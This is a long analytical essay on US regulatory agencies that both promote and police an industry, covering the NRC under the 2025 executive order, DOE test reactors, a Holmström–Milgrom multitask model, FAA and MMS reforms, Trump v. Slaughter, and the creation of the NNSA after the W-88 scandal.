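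President Trump blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the shortage of new reactors in Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. The order noted that utilities completed 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. This comparison overstates the NRC's part. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply in the 1970s while interest rates and construction costs rose, and utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978. More recently, NuScale's first project collapsed in November 2023, ten months after its design was certified, because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far. The NRC made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but nobody has established how many more the country would have without it.

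Congress had already acted on the complaint. The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, which the commissioners adopted in January 2025, describes the NRC as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This is weaker than the AEC's duty to promote, but Congress had again made the regulator partly responsible for the industry's growth.

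Trump's order went much further. He set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor, and told it to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development."

Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whom he had first appointed in 2020. Under the 1974 law, a president could remove a commissioner only for cause, and Hanson said Trump had given none. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction," but Congress had created a commission with members from both parties for nearly the opposite reason.

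By late 2026 the NRC had carried out part of the order. In July it proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. The rewrite was still a proposal on October 22, when the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order. At the end of October, the agency completed new procedures for contested licensing hearings, which should resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America.

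In November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had warned the AEC about the Fermi reactor in 1956. A new rule limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The Fermi breeder would surely have counted as novel, so the panel would still have examined it under this rule. It is less clear that the panel would have examined the valve at Three Mile Island, which was an ordinary part in a familiar kind of reactor.

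### Reactors approved outside the NRC

On the same day as the NRC order, Trump told DOE to approve test reactors itself and to have at least three running by July 4, 2026. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that DOE chose 11 projects in August 2025. Four had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by the deadline. One of them, Aalo Atomics' reactor, went from groundbreaking to criticality in eight months. Oklo's reactor in Texas had also reached criticality by early August.

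The companies did not need NRC licenses because DOE treats these as research reactors under its own authority. Congress had tried to limit that authority in 1974 by requiring the NRC to license any new government reactor meant to demonstrate that a design was suitable for commercial use. In its July announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) described the program as a way to build "first-of-a-kind advanced reactor designs for demonstration." Only the small difference between that purpose and a commercial demonstration keeps these reactors outside the NRC's jurisdiction.

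DOE is also promoting the reactors whose safety it approves. In the same announcement, it credited the program with helping to bring about "a golden age for the nuclear energy industry," and Energy Secretary Chris Wright celebrated beating the president's deadline. The immediate danger is probably modest because Aalo's July test was at zero power, meaning the reactor made almost no heat and accumulated very little radioactive material.

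DOE's approval matters more once a company wants to sell its reactor. Under the October rule, a company applying for a commercial license can cite an earlier approval by DOE or the Department of War as evidence that its design is safe. The NRC explains in the rule that, under Trump's order, reviewers are to look only at new risks and not revisit those the other departments have already addressed. The final text is more careful than the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still show that they comply with the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The AEC's regulators had depended on the reactor developers for experiments. The NRC's reviewers can now also rely on a safety judgment made by a department that promotes reactors, and the value of the 1974 split will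 depend on how willing they are to question that judgment.

### Why a visible task crowds out a hidden one

Economists have a standard explanation for why one official might neglect safety while working honestly at both jobs. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set it out in 1991 in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer hires a worker for several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C that rises faster the more she does. The employer receives a benefit B from the work but cannot observe the effort, only a noisy measure of each result. The noise has variance σ₁² for the first task and σ₂² for the second. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of α₁ per unit of the first measure and α₂ per unit of the second.

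The worker also dislikes risk, to a degree r. When the measure is noisy, much of her bonus depends on luck, and the employer has to pay her extra to accept that. If nobody can measure the second task at all, the best bonus for it is zero, and the best bonus for the first task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. If both tasks draw on the same limited time, C₁₂ is positive. The bonus for the measurable task should then shrink as the unmeasurable task becomes more valuable, and it can fall to zero. An employer who cares about the unmeasurable task may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even when the other task is easy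 to measure.

In a simple model, an official divides ten units of effort between promoting reactors (p) and preventing accidents (s). The public's benefit is √p + 2√s, so prevention matters twice as much, and each extra unit of either task adds less than the one before. The public does best when she spends two units on promotion and eight on prevention. But her superiors can count new reactors and can't count the accidents she prevented. If they give her only a quarter of the credit she deserves for prevention, her own reward is √p + ½√s, and she will spend eight units on promotion and two on prevention.

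| Situation | Promotion | Prevention | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division for the public | 2 | 8 | 7.07 |
| Official follows her rewards | 8 | 2 | 5.66 |
| Superiors double the credit for promotion | 9.4 | 0.6 | 4.60 |

The official in the second row works as hard as the one in the first and may sincerely believe in safety. The third row shows what happens when a president or congressional committee demands faster results from an agency that does both jobs.

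Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker for results without drawing the second away from her work. In the example, Congress would give two units to a promotion office and eight to a safety office, and the safety official could not move her effort into promotion. This is a good argument for the 1974 split, and it fits the AEC's record of spending far more on developing reactors than on regulating them.

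The model also gives some support to the NRC's critics. Separation does not make prevention easier to measure, so a safety official who wants to show results may produce what her superiors can count, such as rules, inspections and pages of analysis, which is roughly what Kemeny's commission found. She also gets no credit for the reactors, so she loses nothing by blocking them all. But the public loses the benefit of promotion, and in the example its total falls from 7.07 to 5.66, the same loss that the conflicted official caused. The two losses are equal only because of the numbers chosen, but excessive caution is a real danger.

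The result also depends on the sign of C₁₂. If building reactors teaches people how to make them safe, work on each task helps with the other, and a joint agency has an advantage. That was the best argument for keeping the AEC together in the 1950s.

### Aviation after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a test case for removing an agency's promotional duty while changing little else. Since 1958 the agency had had a legal duty to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA had known of problems at the airline, and critics blamed the agency's double role. That October, Congress removed the duty to promote air travel, but the FAA still has a duty to promote commercial space launches.

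The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception that the two duties might conflict, not to change the FAA's organization or functions. The same FAA staff therefore went on certifying aircraft in the same way, and they relied increasingly on the manufacturers. Under a system the FAA expanded in the 2000s, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 employees held such roles, and the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 people.

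Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

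The FAA's conduct between the crashes is more troubling. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying and relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding hundreds of airliners had an immediate and certain cost, while the future crashes were a statistical estimate, and officials can give more weight to the certain cost even without a mandate to promote the industry.

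The 737 MAX is therefore weak evidence against separation, because the FAA was never split. It is better evidence that editing a mission statement does little while the regulator still depends on the company it regulates for staff and knowledge. The NRC's mission statement changed in the opposite direction, but that change, too, probably matters less than the deadlines and the dismissal that followed it.

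### Offshore drilling after 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the money, and enforced safety rules. It often took in more than $10 billion a year. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup. By October 2011, one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety, and a third office collected the money.

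A presidential commission on the spill agreed that the desire for revenue had weakened oversight. In January 2011 it recommended a safety agency inside the Interior Department with substantial independence, led by a technical expert whose fixed term would outlast a single administration. Salazar's design gave the safety bureau much less independence. The heads of the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, so the conflict moved up one level, as it had when the AEC gave its regulators their own director in 1961. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

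Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the combined duties caused the failure. His book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) first compares agencies that both regulate and do other work with agencies that have only one kind of job. It relies on scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used under President George W. Bush to grade about a thousand federal programs on their purpose, planning, management and results. On average, the regulators with mixed duties scored worse.

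This gives limited support to the case for separation. The scores measured how well officials could document their goals and results to the budget office, not how many accidents they prevented. Congress may also tend to give mixed duties to agencies whose work is difficult anyway, in which case splitting those agencies would not raise their performance to the level of agencies without mixed duties.

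Carrigan studied the MMS and found that the usual explanation fit it poorly. The agency had already put revenue collection and offshore regulation in separate divisions that had little contact with each other. Its most notorious scandal, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with some of the companies' staff, took place mainly in a revenue office near Denver, far from the people who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. Offshore safety had seemed to be improving before 2010, and presidents and Congress, with much public support, had wanted more drilling. In his account, the regulators mostly did what elected officials asked, and a separate agency with the same instructions might well have done the same.

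Carrigan also stresses the drawbacks of splitting work that belongs together. The terms of a lease affect how a company drills, and the people who write them need to know what the inspectors have seen. An agency with mixed duties may be less clear about its goals but better coordinated. His argument is persuasive about the revenue staff in Denver but less so about the offshore division, where the same managers handled both leasing and safety and where the political demand for drilling would have been hardest to resist. The fixed-term director the commission proposed would at least have given someone inside the government a reason to resist that demand.

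### Who settles the conflict

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, examines what happens to the conflict after a split. Using the same economic reasoning as Holmström and Milgrom, he expects agencies to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that compete with their main task. The Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than the wildlife it protected. He argues that someone still has to choose between timber and wildlife after a separation, but the dispute is now between two agencies and somebody else has to settle it, usually the president, Congress or a court.

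Biber therefore pays attention to how agencies can influence one another. Congress can require one agency to consult another, let the second comment publicly on the first's plans, or give it a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, agencies planning a dam or a timber sale must consult federal wildlife officials, whose written opinion carries great weight in court. An outside agency that can only comment is easy to ignore, while one with a veto may give too little weight to the projects it blocks. Moving the dispute outside a single agency helps mainly by letting other people see it. The AEC's commissioners could sacrifice safety research to the breeder program in private, but two agencies that disagree leave letters that Congress can request.

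The nuclear record since 1975 fits this argument well. The split made the NRC responsible for checking reactors thoroughly and left DOE with most of the responsibility for getting them built quickly, but the two goals still conflicted. In 2025 Trump settled the conflict in DOE's favor through published orders, so the public can see what he decided, as it seldom could with the AEC. The NRC could do little about his decision, and how much it could have done depends on what its independence now means in law.

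### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Trump had narrowed that independence before he dismissed anyone at the NRC. In February 2025, he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant draft rules to the White House for review. He also gave the White House budget director more control over their spending and told their staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The NRC lists it among the orders its October rule had to address.

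Agency heads could have resisted such instructions while a president needed a reason to fire them. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and that the president must be able to dismiss whoever exercises that power. The case was about the FTC, and the Court did not rule on the NRC by name. But the NRC licenses and fines private companies, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named it as one of dozens of commissions likely to become "purely executive agencies." A commissioner in Hanson's position would now have little chance of winning reinstatement.

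The rest of the NRC's legal structure probably survives. Roberts noted that the Court has usually struck down only the removal clause of such a law and left the rest in force. The NRC would keep its five seats and fixed terms, Senate confirmation for new members, and the rule that no more than three may come from one party. It must still find that a reactor adequately protects the public before licensing it. Even if the president chooses who runs the agency, a reactor's opponents can challenge the license in court, and the court can overturn it if the evidence does not support that finding.

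These protections are weaker without job security. Sotomayor pointed out that a president can get around a bipartisan requirement by firing every commissioner from the other party, and that enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair. A commissioner who expects to be fired over a vote may also change it, and no court would learn why. Roberts answered that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president controls it. This is a serious argument, but it works best for failures that become visible before the next election, and a reactor approved too hastily might run for decades before anything goes wrong.

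Roberts left more room for bodies that only gather information. He wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature." He added that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. A body that tests a technology and reports to Congress therefore has a better claim to a head protected from removal than one that can keep a product off the market. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the majority declined to define where executive power ends and Sotomayor's list of exposed agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and cannot fine anyone.

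## The founding of the National Nuclear Security Administration, 1977 to 2001

President Carter and Congress created DOE in 1977 to deal with the energy crisis. The department absorbed more than 40 agencies and offices, including ERDA, which had inherited the nuclear weapons program and its laboratories from the AEC. A 1976 federal study had considered moving the program to the Department of Defense or giving it its own agency, but Congress did neither. One critic told *The Washington Post* that weapons had been half of the AEC's work and a sixth of ERDA's, and would be only a tenth of DOE's.

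The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outsiders who advise the White House on intelligence, later noted that the critic had the proportions wrong, since weapons-related programs still took about $6 billion of DOE's $18 billion in fiscal year 1999. But the critic was right to expect less attention from energy secretaries, who also had to develop new energy sources and run the largest environmental cleanup in history. DOE had nine secretaries in its first 22 years, and few of them knew much about national security.

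Most people at the laboratories worked for contractors, as they had since the wartime bomb project. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore. Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, took over Sandia from AT&T in 1993. Using contractors helped the laboratories recruit scientists who would not have accepted civil service pay and rules, but it meant DOE had to supervise its most secret work through contracts.

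DOE used many people to oversee its laboratories. Sandia, with about 7,500 employees, dealt with 55 federal officials in a nearby area office, a field office of 1,300 in Albuquerque that also covered other sites, and several program offices in Washington. At one point Sandia answered to nine DOE security organizations. The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys spy satellites for the Defense Department, managed more than 1,000 contracts worth tens of billions of dollars with about 250 contract officers. The difference in staffing is striking, even though buying satellites is not the same as overseeing a laboratory.

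### An outside board for safety

DOE also judged the safety of its own weapons plants, because the NRC had no authority over them. Representative John Dingell, who investigated the department for more than a decade, described some of the results in a statement printed in the U.S. Senate's record of a 1999 hearing, *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000). He said operators at the Hanford site in Washington State buried highly radioactive waste in steel drums and then tried for years to hide the damage.

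The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 drew attention to DOE's aging reactors, which made plutonium and tritium for bombs. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check DOE's work from outside. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

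The board can inspect plants, demand documents and hold hearings, but it cannot fine a contractor or shut a plant down. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject them publicly. If it finds an immediate danger, it also sends them to the president. Congress authorized $17.5 million for the board in fiscal year 2000, about 0.3 percent of what DOE had spent on weapons-related programs the year before. The board's influence depends on its access to the plants and on the embarrassment a secretary would feel at rejecting expert advice in public. But the board oversaw safety, and no outside body was permanently responsible for checking how well DOE kept its secrets.

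### The W-88 investigation

In 1995, an American intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese document from a "walk-in," a person who offers secrets without being recruited. The document described seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, carried on the Navy's Trident II submarine missiles. Nobody knew for certain why the informant handed it over.

DOE's intelligence office began looking for the source of the leak, with limited help from the FBI, which later took over. The investigators concentrated on the W-88, bomb designers at the national laboratories, and a four-year period. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this was much too narrow. Key facts about the W-88 had been available to the Defense Department, private contractors and other parts of DOE since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from outside the laboratories.

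Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. The FBI asked to place him under electronic surveillance, but Justice Department lawyers declined. In 1996, an FBI attorney had advised that agents would need the same kind of permission to search his office computer. But Lee had signed waivers in 1995 that allowed officials to monitor it, and the FBI did not learn of the waivers for years.

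Meanwhile, officials in Washington had become alarmed about DOE's defenses against spying in general. A government review in September 1997 made 25 recommendations and noted that DOE had ignored most earlier advice. The directors of the CIA and the FBI then pressed Energy Secretary Federico Peña to act. Several officials wanted an order from the president because they expected DOE's staff to ignore one from the secretary. On February 11, 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which gave DOE a counterintelligence office headed by an FBI executive with direct access to the secretary. The directive also required DOE to write counterintelligence goals into the laboratories' contracts.

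DOE took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan for carrying out the directive. The new counterintelligence chief finished his study on July 1, 1998, the day after Peña resigned. Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, took office in August and submitted an action plan in November, but officials were still arguing about lie-detector tests and whether the program should cover laboratories that did no weapons work. The laboratories received their instructions on March 4, 1999.

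That week the affair became a public scandal. *The New York Times* reported the suspected theft on March 6, and Los Alamos fired Lee two days later. In May, a House select committee led by Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Norm Dicks published an unclassified version of its report on China. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Security Report* (1999) quotes the select committee's unanimous finding that China had stolen classified information on "every currently deployed thermonuclear warhead" in the American ballistic missile arsenal. In a more cautious damage assessment, the CIA judged that spying had probably sped up China's work on future weapons by helping its scientists avoid dead ends.

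Investigators discovered that Lee had copied nuclear weapons codes to an unclassified computer system, a serious breach. DOE inspectors had warned in 1986 that an employee at one of the weapons laboratories could do almost exactly this. In December 1999, a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, none of which accused him of giving secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before the lead FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker released him and apologized for how the government had treated him.

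A Justice Department review also found serious faults in the investigation, and the government has never publicly identified the source of the W-88 information. By the time Lee went free, Congress had reorganized the weapons program in response to the scandal. The laboratories' long record of poor security could still justify the reorganization, but no one had proved that one of their scientists gave away the W-88 information.

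### The Rudman panel

Clinton asked his intelligence advisory board on March 18, 1999, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Its chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, led the inquiry and chose three other board members to join him: Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. In 90 days, they and their staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five laboratories and plants. Clinton let them publish the results, which the board had never done before.

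Rudman's staff counted more than 100 critical reports on DOE security from the previous 20 years, including 29 by Congress's auditors and 61 by DOE itself. The panel therefore spent much of its effort examining why so little had changed. When its members asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the officials usually replied, "It depends." Security staff controlled little money and had little say in decisions. Managers had once approved security clearances to shorten employees' walk from their cars to their offices.

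DOE had also prepared for armed attack when espionage was the more likely threat. Los Alamos owned more than four guns for every armed guard, but the laboratories did little to check the foreign scientists who visited. The panel observed that a foreign agent could not easily shoot his way in but might well get a pass and start a conversation. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, annual foreign visits to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900, and visits by people from sensitive countries more than tripled. DOE budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence in fiscal year 1997 and spent only $2.3 million of it.

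The panel praised Richardson's reforms but did not expect them to last. In 1990, a task force appointed by Secretary James Watkins had proposed major security changes that all but disappeared under the next administration. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of changes in late 1996, which DOE dropped when he left. Richardson had appointed a security "czar," but the czar's policies had to be approved by a council on which he had no seat. Most of its members were managers whose programs those policies would restrict.

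Rudman wanted one person to be clearly responsible for both the weapons work and its protection. "If you get accountability, you will get security," he told the House Armed Services Committee (1999). The panel proposed an Agency for Nuclear Stewardship, either inside DOE with a head who reported only to the secretary, or outside it with a head who reported to the president. The panel's models for the first design included the National Security Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department, as is the government's AI testing center. It cited NASA as a model for the second.

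The members debated the choice at length and officially expressed no preference. They agreed only that the laboratories should never go to the Defense Department. At the Senate hearing, Rudman said the agency should stay in DOE because of its links to the department's other scientific work. He summarized his aim to the House committee as "Do not isolate but insulate."

The panel's evidence for its diagnosis was much stronger than its evidence for the cure. The panel described the previous 20 years as a kind of controlled experiment, in which NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had produced good science with respectable security while DOE had not. But those agencies differed from DOE in much more than organizational structure. NASA publishes most of its science, and DARPA mainly pays other people to do research. The panel acknowledged that reorganization would almost certainly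 not be enough without a change in attitudes at the laboratories.

### "A Berlin Wall"

Richardson told four Senate committees on June 22, 1999, that he could accept 38 of the panel's 43 recommendations. He objected mainly to the separate agency. He argued that a cabinet secretary should have full authority over his department, and that the new agency would cover only about 30 percent of DOE's sites. It would leave out Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado whose waste needed guarding, and Argonne, an Illinois laboratory that did some classified research.

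Richardson also objected to placing the security and counterintelligence chiefs under the official who ran the weapons program. Managers who had to choose between programs and security had usually chosen programs, and he wanted the people who checked security to report to him. He asked Senator Fred Thompson, whose committee investigated DOE, to imagine working for him. Thompson would then hold no hearings and request no documents that the secretary disliked, Richardson said, but "it would not be good oversight." A similar argument had persuaded Congress to split the AEC. Rudman replied, in essence, that DOE had so many overseers that none could be held responsible.

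The scientists worried that a separate weapons agency would cut the laboratories off from open research. After the United States stopped testing bombs underground in 1992, weapons scientists relied on computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which depend on advances in ordinary physics and computing. Richardson warned of a "bureaucratic Berlin Wall" between the weapons laboratories and DOE's other laboratories that would weaken their joint work and make it harder to recruit good people. Foreign scientists were part of that work. Three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian at Oak Ridge had recently won a prize for supercomputing, and in 1995 foreigners earned 40 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering.

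Rudman's panel shared much of this concern and wanted the visits to continue under stricter controls. But the structure it proposed worked against that aim. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, where Los Alamos and Sandia are based, pointed out that other parts of DOE would have to go through the new agency's deputy director to place work at the weapons laboratories. The scandal probably discouraged scientists more than the proposed structure did. After Lee's arrest, some Asian American academics urged colleagues to boycott jobs at the laboratories.

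Bingaman also questioned whether autonomy had anything to do with preventing espionage. DOE's weapons managers had ignored many of the earlier warnings, and in his view they had improved only under outside pressure. Dingell feared that Congress would "put the inmates in charge of the asylum." This was a real weakness in the plan, because separation would protect the weapons program from indifferent DOE leaders, but much of the resistance to security had come from inside the program.

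### Title 32

In August 1999, House and Senate negotiators added the reorganization to the annual defense authorization bill as Title 32, and Clinton signed the bill on October 5. The House bill had contained only a modest measure clarifying who was in charge of the weapons sites. Representative John Spratt, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the final text had received no committee hearings or floor debate of its own. Congress had held hearings on Rudman's proposals but had not examined the wording that would govern the new agency.

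The NNSA's administrator is also an under secretary of energy, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Congress listed 18 areas under the administrator's control, including budgets, contracts, personnel, intelligence, safety and relations with Congress. The administrator could also hire up to 300 scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service rules.

Under Section 3213, NNSA employees take orders only from their own chain of command and, through the administrator, from the energy secretary. The section also bars other DOE officials from directing the contractors' employees, who far outnumber the NNSA's own. If a DOE safety official and an NNSA engineer disagree, they have to take the dispute to the secretary and the administrator, and any resulting order comes down through the NNSA.

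Congress adopted most of the Rudman panel's semi-autonomous design but left out some parts that would have made the agency harder to control.

| Feature | Rudman panel's proposal | Title 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Term of the agency's head | At least five years, not timed to presidential elections | No fixed term |
| Inspector general | The agency's own | None; DOE's keeps the job |
| General counsel | The agency's own | The agency's own |
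| Budget | A separate line | A separate request, plus a five-year spending plan |
| Security and counterintelligence chiefs | Report to the agency's head | Report to the administrator, but the secretary appoints them |
| DOE field offices | Sever all ties | No such break; laboratory directors report to a deputy administrator |

Congress had already required a five-year spending plan from the energy secretary in 1996, and the negotiators noted that the secretary had never produced it. Another provision, which applied a lesson from the Lee investigation, requires anyone using an NNSA computer to consent in writing to searches by investigators and says that users can expect no privacy on it.

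The secretary kept a good deal of power over the NNSA. He still set its policy, could overrule the administrator's own policies, and remained responsible for making sure the agency obeyed environmental and safety laws. He could also send other DOE officials to review NNSA programs and recommend changes. He could delegate his authority over the administrator only to the deputy secretary, so the law protected the NNSA from almost everyone in DOE except these two officials.

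### One official, two jobs

Clinton began to undo that protection on the day he signed the bill. In his signing statement, he told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself until further notice and to assign DOE officials to NNSA posts while keeping their DOE jobs. On October 22, Richardson gave two members of Congress an amendment that would have let him delegate authority over the NNSA to his staff again. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000), he strongly implied that he would testify before their panel only if it supported the amendment.

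The two members were Mac Thornberry, a Republican, and Ellen Tauscher, a Democrat, who led a special panel the committee had set up to monitor the reorganization. Richardson sent Congress his plan for the new agency on January 7, 2000. Under the plan, DOE's directors of security and counterintelligence, its general counsel and its deputy general counsel would also hold the same posts in the NNSA. Field office managers would serve in both organizations too, and other DOE employees would fill some of the remaining support jobs.

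DOE could argue that this was legal, because Congress had said that nobody outside the NNSA could direct its staff but had not expressly said that one person could not work on both sides. A dual-hatted lawyer might claim to answer to the administrator when doing NNSA work and to the rest of DOE at other times. In practice, someone whose career depended on the department would find it hard to defend the NNSA against the department. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, concluded that the arrangement would be "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law."

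In its assessment that February, the special panel agreed and found that the plan would preserve much of what Congress had meant to change. Contractors would still report through the field offices, and DOE's general counsel would supervise all the NNSA's lawyers. Under Richardson's earlier reorganization, Livermore even reported to DOE's Office of Science. The plan did not explain how the NNSA would prepare its separate budget or use its new hiring powers. Panel members who toured the weapons sites found that DOE had consulted few of the people who worked there. Employees at the sites generally welcomed the law or expected it to make little difference.

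Spratt refused to sign the assessment. He was uneasy about dual-hatting too, but thought his colleagues should also have asked whether Title 32 could work. Separate lawyers and congressional staff would cost money and might contradict DOE's, and he did not see how a secretary could oversee the agency without delegating the work. Like Bingaman, he found it strange to give more autonomy to an organization "set on doing things its own way." He noted that the AEC had been highly autonomous and that taxpayers were still paying to clean up after it.

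Spratt's questions about cost were fair, but they were reasons to amend the law rather than to work around it. Richardson's plan also undermined his own argument for independent checks. When the NNSA began work on March 1, 2000, he was both energy secretary and acting administrator, so he reported to himself in the chain of command that Congress had designed.

The Senate ended that arrangement on June 14, when it voted 97 to 0 to confirm Clinton's nominee to run the NNSA, John Gordon, an Air Force general and deputy director of the CIA. While his nomination was pending, Los Alamos had disclosed that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault. Searchers found the drives behind a photocopier two days after the vote.

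Congress then closed the gap in Title 32 by banning dual-hatting in the next defense authorization act, which Clinton signed on October 30, 2000. The ban exempts only the administrator, who must be an under secretary, and the admiral in charge of naval reactors. Congress also ordered a plan for reorganizing the field offices.

The same act gave Gordon a three-year term and allowed the president to remove him only for cause. Congress gave this protection only to the first administrator. The protection kept Gordon in office when a new president and energy secretary arrived in January 2001. Similar transitions had ended earlier reforms.

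## The commissions that judged the National Nuclear Security Administration, 2001 to 2026

John Gordon left the NNSA in 2002, and his successors had no special protection against dismissal. The agency kept up its most important work, and even its harshest critics acknowledged that its scientists could still vouch for the existing warheads without test explosions. Its record on security and construction was much worse, and a series of commissions asked whether its unusual legal position was to blame.

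### Missing disks and stolen names

In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. The laboratory's director stopped almost all work there, and some programs took months to restart. Estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Somebody had made inventory labels for them but never used them.

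Two years later, police went to a trailer home in Los Alamos on an unrelated call and found classified documents that a contractor's archivist had taken from the laboratory. In January 2007, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman forced out the NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, over the agency's security failures. Although security had failed, Bodman knew which official to hold responsible, as the Rudman panel had intended.

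The NNSA's separation from the rest of DOE caused neither lapse, since Los Alamos had a long record of poor security before 2000, but it did little to prevent them. The Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007) attributes the agency's security problems partly to a lack of staff. In 2005, the federal office supervising Los Alamos had nine of the 18 security specialists it needed. The NNSA's own administrator had ordered a reorganization that cut its federal workforce by about 17 percent without first working out which skills the agency needed.

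Separation made one failure worse. In mid-2005, someone broke into an unclassified NNSA computer system and took the names and social security numbers of 1,502 people. Nobody told them until June 2006, after the theft had come up at a congressional hearing. DOE and the NNSA had separate counterintelligence offices, and GAO cites the case as an example of confusion over their responsibilities.

### The break-in at Y-12

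Early on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building where the NNSA stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and had time to paint slogans and splash blood on the walls.

The intruders had set off alarms on the way in, but the response was slow. Richard Mies, a retired admiral who later helped lead a congressional study of the NNSA, said in testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017) that the guards had become complacent because the command center had long been receiving 600 or more false or nuisance alarms a day. One company had the contract to run the plant and another the contract to guard it, which made it harder to hold either responsible.

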